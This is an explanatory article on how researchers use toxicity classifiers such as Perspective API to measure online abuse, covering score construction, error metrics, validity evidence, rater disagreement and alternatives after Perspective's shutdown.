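# Toxicity classifiers as measuring instruments: how researchers score online abuse, and whether the scores are valid

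## How a toxicity score is made and what researchers do with it

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes text and returns a number from 0 to 1, its toxicity score. The higher the score, the more likely people would be to judge the text toxic, a loose word for insults, threats, slurs and other hostile language. Newspapers and social media platforms use these programs to sort comments for their moderators. Researchers run thousands or millions of posts through a classifier and treat the scores as data on how much abuse there is, who writes it, and what makes it rise or fall.

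For most of the past decade, researchers have usually used Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will switch it off on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

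A toxicity score depends on a definition of toxicity, the people who labelled examples, the model trained to imitate their labels, and the version of that model used. Researchers usually also set a threshold above which they count a text as toxic. Together these make up the measuring instrument, and a fault in any of them can affect a published result.

### From one comment to a finding

The best-documented example of the procedure is *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), the study from which Perspective grew. *Ex Machina* studied how common personal attacks are on the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and each other. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw. Their corpus held 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, far too many for people to label.

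Suppose one of those comments tells another editor to learn to read before touching the article again. The researchers showed comments like this to workers on a crowdsourcing site and asked whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. Raters could answer that the comment attacked its recipient, attacked a third party, quoted an attack, attacked in some other way, or did not attack anyone. To qualify, they had to answer at least seven of ten test questions correctly, and the site mixed more test questions in with the real ones. At least ten people judged each comment. Suppose seven out of ten call this one an attack.

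In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9%, which leaves a model few examples to learn from. So the researchers added 78,126 comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

Researchers then turn the ten answers into one number, either by taking the majority vote, which records our comment as 1, an attack, or by recording the share of raters who called it an attack, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both. The choice changes what the score means, because a model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most raters would call a text an attack, while a model trained on shares estimates the fraction of raters who would.

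The simpler of their two types of model, logistic regression, works like this. The program breaks a comment into short strings of one to five characters and gives each string a weight. It adds up the weights of the strings it finds and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x records the presence of a string, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the human labels, as measured by the cross-entropy, −[y·log(s) + (1 − y)·log(1 − s)], where y is the label and s is the score. For our comment, y = 0.7, so the cross-entropy is smallest when s = 0.7. Character strings worked better than whole words, probably because a misspelled word still shares some strings with the correct spelling, as "idi0t" shares "idi" with "idiot". Training on shares also worked better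 than training on majority votes, even for predicting the majority vote.

To test how well such a model can stand in for the crowd, the researchers collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 comments. They used ten of the ratings to set the reference answer and measured how well small groups of the remaining raters predicted it. The logistic model predicted it better than the pooled judgment of three raters. Compared with five raters, it did about as well on one measure and worse on the other. This test compares the model only with more raters from the same crowd, 4,053 people about whom the researchers knew little.

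Once trained, the model can score comments that no rater has seen. Wulczyn and colleagues counted every comment that scored above 0.425 as an attack. They chose this threshold because false alarms and misses cancel out there, so the flag rate (the share of texts that the classifier counts as toxic) matches the share that humans would find. They also used labelled comments to check that the two shares matched in each year, and for both logged-in and anonymous authors. The classifier counted 3.1% of the 191,460 comments that anonymous editors wrote in 2015 as attacks, against 0.5% of the 2,023,559 comments from registered users. Anonymous comments were six times as likely to be attacks, but they made up fewer than half of all attacks because registered users wrote far more comments.

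Later studies mostly skip the first half of this work. They take scores from a ready-made classifier and start by choosing a threshold, which usually lies between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) in *Toxic Bias*. Some set it much higher. Nogara and colleagues describe a study of YouTube comments after Islamist terror attacks that counted only comments scoring above 0.9 for attacks on identity, which made up 2.7% of its French data and 6.3% of its British data. Other studies use no threshold. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averages five of Perspective's scores into a single number per tweet. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) drew on 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network, and used a continuous toxicity score as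 the outcome in a statistical model. Upvotes on a user's hateful comments predicted more toxic comments from that user over the next week and month. Researchers can also average such scores by month to show a trend.

Some texts never receive a score. *Collective moderation* lost 17,384 tweets that contained only an image or were in a language Perspective does not support, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports losing tweets that contained only links.

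### Counting the errors

Researchers judge a classifier by comparing its output with gold labels, which are human judgments of the same texts, usually combined by majority vote. The error rates that Wulczyn and colleagues report for their threshold correspond to roughly the following counts for 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments.

| | Gold label: attack | Gold label: no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
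| Classifier flags it | 57 | 34 | 91 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 34 | 9,875 | 9,909 |
| Total | 91 | 9,909 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, here 57 of 91, or 63%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 34 of 9,909, or 0.34%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks. The classifier flagged 91 comments in total (57 + 34), so precision is also 63%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.63.

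The false-positive rate is only a third of one percent, but harmless comments outnumber attacks by more than a hundred to one, so more than a third of the flagged comments are false alarms. Precision therefore depends heavily on where the texts come from. If both error rates stayed the same among the comments of blocked users, where 16.9% are attacks, precision would rise to about 97%. Accuracy is of little use when attacks are this rare. The classifier agrees with the gold label 99.3% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would agree 99.1% of the time.

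Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two labellers agree beyond chance, as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two labellers who each flagged 91 comments in 10,000 at random would agree 98.2% of the time, so kappa here is (0.9932 − 0.9820) / (1 − 0.9820), or about 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to many raters who each judge only some of the texts. The Wikipedia raters had an alpha of 0.45, which is in line with other crowdsourced studies of online hostility but far from consensus.

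The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

All these figures measure agreement with raters, which doesn't settle whether a score is reliable or valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same text gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, the explicitly defined thing that researchers want to measure. A program that counted swear words would be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of abuse, because friends swear at each other and threats can be politely worded.

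### Perspective from 2017 to 2021

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team turned the Wikipedia work into a public service. It went live in February 2017, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). That June, the *New York Times* announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments before the year was out. According to the news site OODA Loop, Perspective was handling roughly 500 million requests a day by 2021.

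Jigsaw also released much of its labelled data. Its *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Both datasets were used for public machine-learning competitions, and a third competition was for models that work across languages. Developers of many rival classifiers trained them on these comments and Jigsaw's labels.

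Perspective gives a text up to six main scores, which Jigsaw calls attributes. Toxicity is the most prominent, and most studies use it. Severe toxicity is a stricter version that reacts less to friendly swearing. The other four are insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. The *perspective package*, a free add-on for the statistics language R, describes identity attacks as negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity. All four began as experimental models with less training data and less testing. In 2020 only toxicity and severe toxicity had full production status, so early studies that relied on the identity-attack score were using an experimental model.

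Perspective API at first used a separate model for each language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes the single multilingual model that Jigsaw built to replace them. It processes text as raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, without a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it weighs blocks of one to four bytes against each other, combines them into its own word fragments, and passes these to a transformer, the type of neural network also used in today's chatbots. Jigsaw wanted the model to handle misspellings, emojis and sentences that switch between languages.

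The model first learned to fill in deleted stretches of text. Half of this text came from the web and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. The model then learned to predict human toxicity labels on 38 million records, most of them English, drawn from texts that Perspective's users had sent in. Users could prevent storage by setting a flag in the request, so researchers who left it unset may have supplied training data for the instrument.

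The new model was barely better on English than the Perspective model then in service, with an AUC of 0.977 against 0.974. It mainly helped with languages that had no usable model before. On 9 December 2021 Jigsaw launched models for ten of these, including Arabic, Chinese, Swedish and Hinglish, which brought the total to 18 languages. English and the other languages already supported kept their existing models for the time being. A study that scored English tweets in early 2022 and cites Lees and colleagues for its method is therefore probably describing a model it did not use. Users could not easily tell which model had scored their text, because Jigsaw updated its models without version numbers.

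### The first 501 characters

Jigsaw's documentation allowed up to 20 kilobytes of text per request, or around 20,000 characters of English. In 2023, Talas and Hutchings showed in *Hacker's Paradise* that most of a text that long would not have affected the score.

Talas and Hutchings came across the problem while studying song lyrics on a cybercrime forum. One post full of swearing had a toxicity score of only 0.18, but the score rose to 0.63 when they deleted a few mild remarks about the song that came before the lyrics. They then placed harmless filler of various lengths before each of 120 posts. Scores fell as the filler got longer, and once it reached 501 characters, every post got the same score. Even when the filler was 501 blank spaces, the score was always 0.14. Perspective returned no error and reported that the score covered the full text. Talas and Hutchings reported the behaviour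 to the Perspective team as a bug.

The number is close to the 512-byte input length that Lees and colleagues used to train their model. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model itself has a limit.

The cut-off hardly matters for tweets, since a standard tweet has at most 280 characters. It matters more for forum posts. The lyrics posts averaged 1,054 characters, and fewer than a quarter fitted within the limit. Web pages and long chatbot answers are affected even more. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), a study of how to make language models less toxic, scored ten documents whole, in chunks of 2,000 characters and in chunks of 5,000, and got three different results each time. Such differences would be expected if the cut-off was already in place, because the model would have scored different passages under each method. Even the 2,000-character chunks would have left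 three-quarters of the text unscored.

### What researchers used it for

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, give the fullest count of Perspective's research uses. They searched three scholarly databases and assessed the full text of 397 papers. With 12 more that they found by following citations, they counted 241 papers that use or study the tool.

In the largest group, 83 papers, researchers compared Perspective with a classifier they had built or tested it on a dataset they had assembled. In another 61, they used it to evaluate language models, typically by having a model complete a sentence and then scoring the completion. In 50 papers, researchers used it to measure online discourse, as in the studies of Parler and YouTube above. In 29, developers used it to filter training data, removing the text it flagged before training a language model. The last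 18 papers were critiques of the tool.

These proportions are uncertain. Half of the records in the search came from an archive of computational linguistics papers and only 14 of 768 came from Web of Science, a general index, so the count is probably too low for the social sciences. The total is surely too low as well, since Nogara and colleagues had already found more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mention Perspective, though some of these may not have used it. The sorting of papers by whether they used the tool seems sound, because a language model used as a cross-check agreed with the human labeller on 97% of papers. They agreed on the type of use for only 80%, and the human reviewer settled the differences by going back to the papers.

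Researchers need very different things from Perspective when they test it and when they measure with it. The 83 comparisons report its mistakes as findings, but in the 140 papers that used it to measure, filter or evaluate, its mistakes affect the results without being visible to the reader.

### Why it became the standard

Researchers adopted Perspective first of all because it was free. It returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise a project's quota on request, so even a doctoral student could score millions of posts. It was also easy to use, because researchers didn't have to train a model or involve a specialist. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, the user only has to get a key, paste in a text and name the score they want.

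The timing of the launch also helped. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it came just as harassment campaigns and new laws, such as Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act, were pushing platforms towards automated moderation and researchers towards automated detection. Google's name, the link with Wikimedia and the *New York Times*'s use of the tool gave it credibility before outsiders had validated it. Jigsaw was also more open than most companies, publishing datasets, model descriptions and evidence of its own models' biases.

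Hartmann and colleagues infer that, after a few years, researchers kept using Perspective out of habit and because they needed the same tool to compare their figures with earlier papers. Each new paper that used it gave later authors another reason to do the same. Hartmann and colleagues base this on the pattern of use and on theories of how standards take hold, and they did not ask researchers why they chose Perspective. The inference is plausible, especially because many researchers kept using the tool after critics had documented serious biases. Perspective's quality also played some part. In tests on real-world posts, it did better than academic hate-speech classifiers, though it still performed poorly.

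### The closure and the candidates to follow

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company processed requests for access and larger quotas until February 2026, and existing users can keep scoring texts until 31 December. The service was still running as of 6 December. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and says "there is now less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind.

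Researchers who need a toxicity score in January have four main options:

- Detoxify, a free Python library from the company Unitary, which trained one model on the data of each of the three Jigsaw competitions; Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* lists seven languages for the multilingual one.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that scores a text on thirteen categories of harm but gives no overall toxicity score, so that *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* had to take the highest category score instead.
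- Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which researchers can download and run themselves, and which take a written policy as the definition of what to flag.
- LLM labellers, meaning general-purpose large language models that a researcher prompts to judge whether a text is toxic.

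## What toxicity means and what studies take it to measure

Researchers have to decide what the score should measure before choosing among these tools, but those who used Perspective often left that decision to Jigsaw.

Social scientists usually turn an idea into a number in steps. They start with a concept, a broad idea that people argue about, such as abuse in politics. They narrow it to a construct by writing down what counts and what doesn't. Then they choose an operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number. Hartmann and colleagues take this account from the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), and from Jacobs and Wallach (2021) and Wallach and colleagues (2025), who brought it to machine learning.

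Suppose a researcher wants to know how common abuse in politics is. The researcher could define the construct as public statements in which a legislator demeans an opponent as a person, and operationalise it as the share of legislators' tweets with a toxicity score above 0.7. One critic could object that the construct leaves out contempt for voters. Another could accept the construct but point out that legislators can demean each other without using any of the words that raise a toxicity score. If the researcher goes straight from the concept of abuse to the score, the second critic has no stated construct to check the score against.

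### Five kinds of evidence

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) advise researchers to validate a text-based measure again each time they apply it to a new kind of material. They argue in *ValiTex*, their framework for validating such measures, that researchers can justify a text model only by its record on similar problems, not from a theory of language. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier and co-authors found that researchers named the type of validity evidence for only 9% of the validation steps they reported.

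Five types matter most for toxicity scores, and each has a practical test:

- Content: do the scores respond to everything in the construct? Write comments that cover every form of toxicity in the definition, including polite ones, and see which score low.
- Convergent: do the scores agree with other measures of the same construct? Compare them with people's own reports of how often they write rude posts.
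- Discriminant: do the scores stay apart from things outside the construct? Score swearing without hostility.
- Predictive: do the scores forecast what the definition implies? Check whether people leave after reading high-scoring comments.
- Consequences of use: what happens when someone acts on the scores? Hide high-scoring posts and see who is better or worse off.

*Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo, Dixon and Thain, 2020) provides some of the best convergent evidence for Perspective. People who reported being uncivil more often in online political discussions also wrote posts that scored higher. Dixon and Thain had helped create Perspective, though that is no reason to doubt the correlation. A bigger limitation is that the result is about differences between people rather than the accuracy of scores on single posts. Errors on single posts can average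 out over a person's history, so a tool can rank users fairly well while misjudging many of their comments.

*Critical Perspectives*, by Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, tested content and got a worse result. They wrote a set of comments to cover kinds of toxicity that earlier benchmarks had missed, and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

Birkenmaier and colleagues do not use Perspective for measurement because its owner can change the model without anyone noticing. Their objection is about whether a study can be repeated, since a tool could be valid on the day a researcher used it and still be impossible to check a year later.

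### Jigsaw's definition and what raters were told

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. It chose this wording partly because raters agreed more readily on which comments fit it than they did with other terms for problem comments. Their agreement doesn't show that they were judging the right thing.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the scheme Jigsaw gave its raters counted a comment as toxic if it met either part of the definition. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are rude, 50 are likely to make people leave, and 30 are both. The published definition requires both conditions, so it covers 30 comments. A rule that accepts either condition covers 80 + 50 − 30 = 100. A model that learned from the second rule would label more than three times as many comments toxic as a reader of the definition would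 expect.

How far this happened is less certain than Hartmann and colleagues suggest. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes rating instructions from one of Jigsaw's public competitions that still join the two parts. Raters were to call a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "somewhat likely" to make "you" leave the conversation or discourage you from speaking up, so a rater who followed the wording literally would require both.

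Even so, the raters' task differed from the definition. The definition is about people in general, but the instructions were worded in terms of "you", so raters guessed how they themselves would react. No one observed whether people left, and a paid worker who reads comments one at a time has no discussion to leave. The instructions also included a higher grade, "very toxic", for comments that are very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. The description of the lower grade does not include hatefulness, so the two grades differ in kind as well as in degree. The classifiers trained on these labels used them pooled together.

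Perspective's other attributes don't clarify what toxicity means. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw defined each attribute in a single sentence and did not explain how insult, threat, profanity and identity attack relate to toxicity, or whether they cover all of it.

It is possible to be much more explicit. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built a scale that runs from hate speech at one end to counterspeech, which opposes hate, at the other. About 10,000 American crowdworkers rated 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on several component questions. A faceted Rasch model then combines the answers. In its standard form it is

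log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that a rater picks answer k on a question, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to agree with, α is how lenient the rater is, and τₖ is the extra step up to answer k. The researchers want θ, and the other terms strip out the effects of the question and the rater. Because their classifier predicts the components first, a user can see why a comment got its score. It predicted the scale better than Perspective did, which is unsurprising, since Jigsaw had not designed Perspective to measure that construct.

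### Does toxicity drive people away?

The second half of Jigsaw's definition is a claim about behaviour, so it could be false. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested it most directly. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that, for the first two weeks, only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid all posts, comments and replies that scored above 0.3 for toxicity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants. The other 351 saw everything. For English text, the scores came from Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so its scores are based on Jigsaw's concept of toxicity.

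The extension hid 6.6% of the content that the platforms tried to show these users, and it cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the minutes user i spent on a platform on day t, α is that user's usual level, δ is whatever changed for everyone on that day of the study, and ε is the remaining variation. D is 1 while the extension was hiding posts for that user and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of hiding posts.

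β was negative, though it should be positive if toxic comments push readers out. Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9.2%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (6.8%). The estimate for Twitter was also negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although users opened Twitter 1.4 fewer times a day. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

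There are some reasons for caution. When the extension hid a toxic reply on Twitter, it also hid every later reply in the thread, so treated users had less to read. When the researchers counted everything the platforms offered, including hidden posts, Facebook use still fell by 23%, but they detected no change on Twitter or YouTube. Scoring also takes time, typically about 0.4 seconds, and the researchers registered a follow-up trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension*, to test whether such delays spoil the user's experience. The overall effect was small, at 0.054 standard deviations on their combined index of engagement.

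A second experiment, which used no extension, supports the first. The researchers showed posts to 4,120 people online, and those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite similar findings from studies of ordinary behaviour, in which hostility towards the other political side was the best predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter, and toxic Twitter conversations drew larger and deeper trees of replies.

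However, the experiment measured time on a platform, while Jigsaw's definition concerns leaving a discussion, and someone can leave a toxic thread but keep scrolling. Most people in the study were also bystanders to most of what they read, so the average could easily hide the departure of the few people under attack. Toxicity may therefore still drive some people away, but the results do rule out treating departure as a general effect of toxic text on readers, which is how the definition is worded.

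Engagement is also a poor guide to whether people are better off, because a user who hates a post may still be unable to resist reading the replies. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked people how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. People seemed to want more for a hateful post without swearing than for a neutral one, though the evidence was weak. They wanted no more than usual for a post with swearing but no hate, and they found it more entertaining than a version without the swearing. Hiding posts by toxicity score removes both the hateful posts and the ones that only contain swearing.

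### Four comments that separate the constructs

Researchers use several terms for hostile language as if they were interchangeable. Incivility is a needlessly disrespectful tone towards a discussion, its participants or its topic. Hate speech targets people because of a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Offensive language is wording that many people find coarse or insulting. A personal attack targets an individual. Wulczyn and colleagues asked their raters to look for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

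Most insults in a comment section fit several of these at once, so the differences are easy to miss except in less typical comments.

| Comment | Toxic by Jigsaw's definition | Uncivil | Hate speech | Offensive language | Personal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courteous post arguing that the country should expel a religious minority | Arguably | Not in tone | Yes | Not in wording | No |
| A friend swearing at a friend over a missed penalty | No | No | No | Yes | No |
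| A gay man using an anti-gay slur for himself | No | No | No | Depends on the reader | No |
| A woman quoting the abuse she received in order to condemn it | No | No | No | Only in the quotation | No |

The first comment is the hardest to score for toxicity. Whether it is toxic depends on what "unreasonable" covers and on whose departure counts. A member of the minority might well leave, while the author's allies would see nothing rude. Classifiers tend to give such comments low scores. Patrícia Rossini, who studies political communication, had students code more than 42,000 American and British tweets about immigration and ran them through automated classifiers. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes on her talk, reports that profanity and insults scored highest, while discrimination, hostility and character assassination did not score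 highly.

Classifiers catch some polite bigotry. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave Detoxify the sentence "Women are not as smart as men", which has no rude words, and got a score of 0.63. Their extension would have hidden it, but a study with a threshold of 0.7 would count it as non-toxic.

The other three comments pose the opposite problem. Unitary warns in its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, that Detoxify treats swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Hartmann and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers labelled counterspeech as hateful because they could not distinguish using an insult from mentioning one. Reclaimed slurs are on their list of texts that Perspective flags too often.

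These errors occur because Perspective receives only a short text, so it must give the same words the same score whether a friend or a stranger wrote them. Scholars have defined hate speech by its content, by the speaker's intent and by the harm it does, but only the content is in the text. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), a survey experiment on American political candidates, argues that incivility is a perception that depends on context and has no objective existence. If that is right, a score for an isolated text can at best estimate how a particular group of people would perceive it.

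Ordinary users also distinguish intolerance from incivility. *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments* defines intolerance as statements that are meant to harm and that break the norms of a democratic society, such as violent threats. It defines incivility as rudeness, such as swearing, which can still leave room for a useful discussion. Intolerant statements made users more inclined to delete a comment, but uncivil ones did not. A study that combines the two in one score can therefore report a rise in "toxicity" even though intolerance has fallen, because people are swearing more.

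### How the scores fare against human coding

Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested how well Perspective measures political incivility, a use that political scientists had already adopted. They compared its scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, two-thirds of the tweets that Perspective flagged were civil, and it missed two-thirds of the uncivil ones.

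An F1 score also depends on how common the target is, so it helps to compare it with the score from flagging every tweet, which Perspective does at a threshold of 0. Recall is then 1, precision equals the true share of uncivil tweets, p, and F1 is 2p / (1 + p). No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, so at most about 20% of the tweets were uncivil. Perspective did no better than flagging everything if the share was close to 20%, but if it was far lower, the scores carried some information, though too little to identify uncivil tweets.

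The result matters for studies such as *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. The abstract calls the tool, Perspective, a "validated" classifier, but earlier researchers had validated it on online comments, and legislators write differently from commenters. A trend can still be real despite a poor F1, since errors that stay constant over the years can cancel out, but researchers have to show that the errors stayed constant.

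News broadcasts gave a similar result. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) used human ratings of the civility of American news and concluded that toxicity models are inadequate for analysing it. Scores rose with incivility, but Perspective matched the human raters only 51% of the time, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Perspective missed sarcasm and overestimated incivility on both PBS and Fox. The researchers also scored 2,671 single words from the transcripts and found high scores for "Muslim", "gay" and "women". VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) reports that words about violence also scored high. Scoring those words as toxic is a failure of discriminant validity, because news programmes need them to report events such as murders.

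Mihaljević and Steffen (2022) found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Much antisemitism takes the form of codes and conspiracy stories. *Decoding Hate*, from the Decoding Antisemitism project, describes this material as something its audience understands but automated filters largely miss. The project has an interest in arguing this because it promotes a different method, but the argument fits the low scores that Rossini found for discrimination.

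The most encouraging result comes from Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2026), in *Profiling digital hate*. Instead of relying on the toxicity score, they used several of Perspective's attributes together. They had people code 4,000 English YouTube comments about the Israel–Hamas war as uncivil, intolerant or neither, and fitted statistical models that predict the human codes from the attribute scores. In the simplest kind of model, each attribute gets its own weight:

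log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁·(identity attack) + b₂·(insult) + b₃·(profanity) + …

where P is the probability that a comment is intolerant. A second set of weights predicts incivility. The researchers also tried additive models, in which the effect of each attribute can follow a curve.

Identity attack strongly predicted intolerance, while insult and profanity indicated incivility. A researcher who uses only the toxicity score therefore loses the distinction between intolerance and incivility. The combination of attributes classified comments somewhat less well than a recent deep learning model, but it is easier to interpret, and researchers without technical training can use it.

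This is good but limited evidence for the attributes. All the comments came from one platform and concerned a conflict in which religion and nationality are constantly at issue, so there was plenty for the identity attack attribute to detect. It might work less well on intolerant comments that don't name a group. The method also needs hand-coded comments to set the weights, so researchers who use it still have to do much of the validation that a ready-made score seemed to make unnecessary.

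### Is the tool at fault, or the claims?

A defender of Perspective could reply that most of these tests are unfair. Jigsaw originally built it to help human moderators, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, and a moderator can read a flagged comment in its thread and allow friendly swearing. On this view, Perspective may measure toxicity well, and the fault lies with researchers who treated its toxicity scores as measures of hate speech or incivility. Hartmann and colleagues, among its sharpest critics, concede that they may have under-represented the settings where it worked well. They also note that Jigsaw's openness made Perspective's failures easier to document than those of its competitors.

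The reply is persuasive against the results on Congress, television news and antisemitism, which all test the score against a construct that Jigsaw never defined. It also fits the three patterns that Hartmann and colleagues see in published work. Some researchers use the toxicity score to study toxic language. Others use identity attack as a stand-in for hate speech and usually admit that the two differ. The rest use the toxicity score to write about hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models, without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues include Frimer and colleagues in this last group. Researchers can do better with little effort. Motte, who also studied tweets by members of Congress, kept Perspective's score as the main measure but added a large language model with a definition of offensive speech that excludes respectful criticism, so readers can see which construct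 each result refers to.

But the reply only works if Perspective measures toxicity well, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Lees and colleagues reported a high AUC for English, which shows close agreement with human labels. Hartmann and colleagues object that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data. A high benchmark score then shows that the model has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity as Jigsaw defined it.

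Some of the errors also fall within the tool's own scope. A woman who quotes abuse in order to condemn it is not being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, so a high score for her comment is wrong by Jigsaw's own definition. So is a high score for the word "Muslim" on its own. Jigsaw also did not limit the tool to moderation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that its documentation suggested a threshold of 0.7 for research on harassment, which encourages researchers to treat the scores as measurements.

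The defence holds if toxicity means how likely raters like Jigsaw's are to call a text toxic when they read it on its own, which is a narrower construct than the one Jigsaw published. This is reasonable to measure in a study of rudeness under news articles, because most of the training comments came from similar discussions. But it does not measure who leaves a discussion, and its quality depends on the raters, who often disagreed with each other.

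## Human ratings as the standard of truth

A gold label is usually the majority vote of a few paid raters. It is a fair test of a classifier only if another group of raters would have given the same label and the original raters are the people whose judgment the study is about, and for many comments neither condition is met.

### How often people disagree

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 American adults about 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan. Participants rated the comments in batches of 20 on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment, and their ratings differed for 85% of the comments.

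This figure is too high for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose comments that people were likely to dispute. In a pilot, raters had agreed least about comments with middling Perspective scores, so the researchers drew half of the final sample from comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. A comment also counted as disputed if four raters called it slightly toxic and the fifth moderately toxic.

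Raters did agree about some harmless comments. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, and all five raters agreed on 28% of these, or about 15% of the sample. But only 15% of all comments received five identical ratings, so raters almost never agreed unanimously on how toxic a toxic comment was. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose the same categories of abuse, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time. Kumar and colleagues take this as a warning about classifiers that score each kind of abuse separately, as Perspective does.

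### Who the raters are

Some kinds of people consistently give higher toxicity ratings than others, so adding more raters doesn't cancel out their differences as it would careless mistakes. Kumar and colleagues counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or above as a vote for toxic, and estimated how each of a rater's traits changed the odds of such a vote when the other traits stayed the same.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
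|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | × 1.48 |
| Advanced degree | High school only | × 1.37 |
| Parent | Not a parent | × 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | × 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | × 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | × 0.78 |

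At these odds, if a rater calls 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would call about 41% toxic. People who had witnessed abuse rated fewer comments toxic, perhaps because they had seen worse. Raters answered the questions about their experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

The survey found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals. Opposite effects may cancel out in the political result, which averages over all kinds of comments. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English and five with swear words. Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37 with conservatism) and the swearing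 more offensive (0.17).

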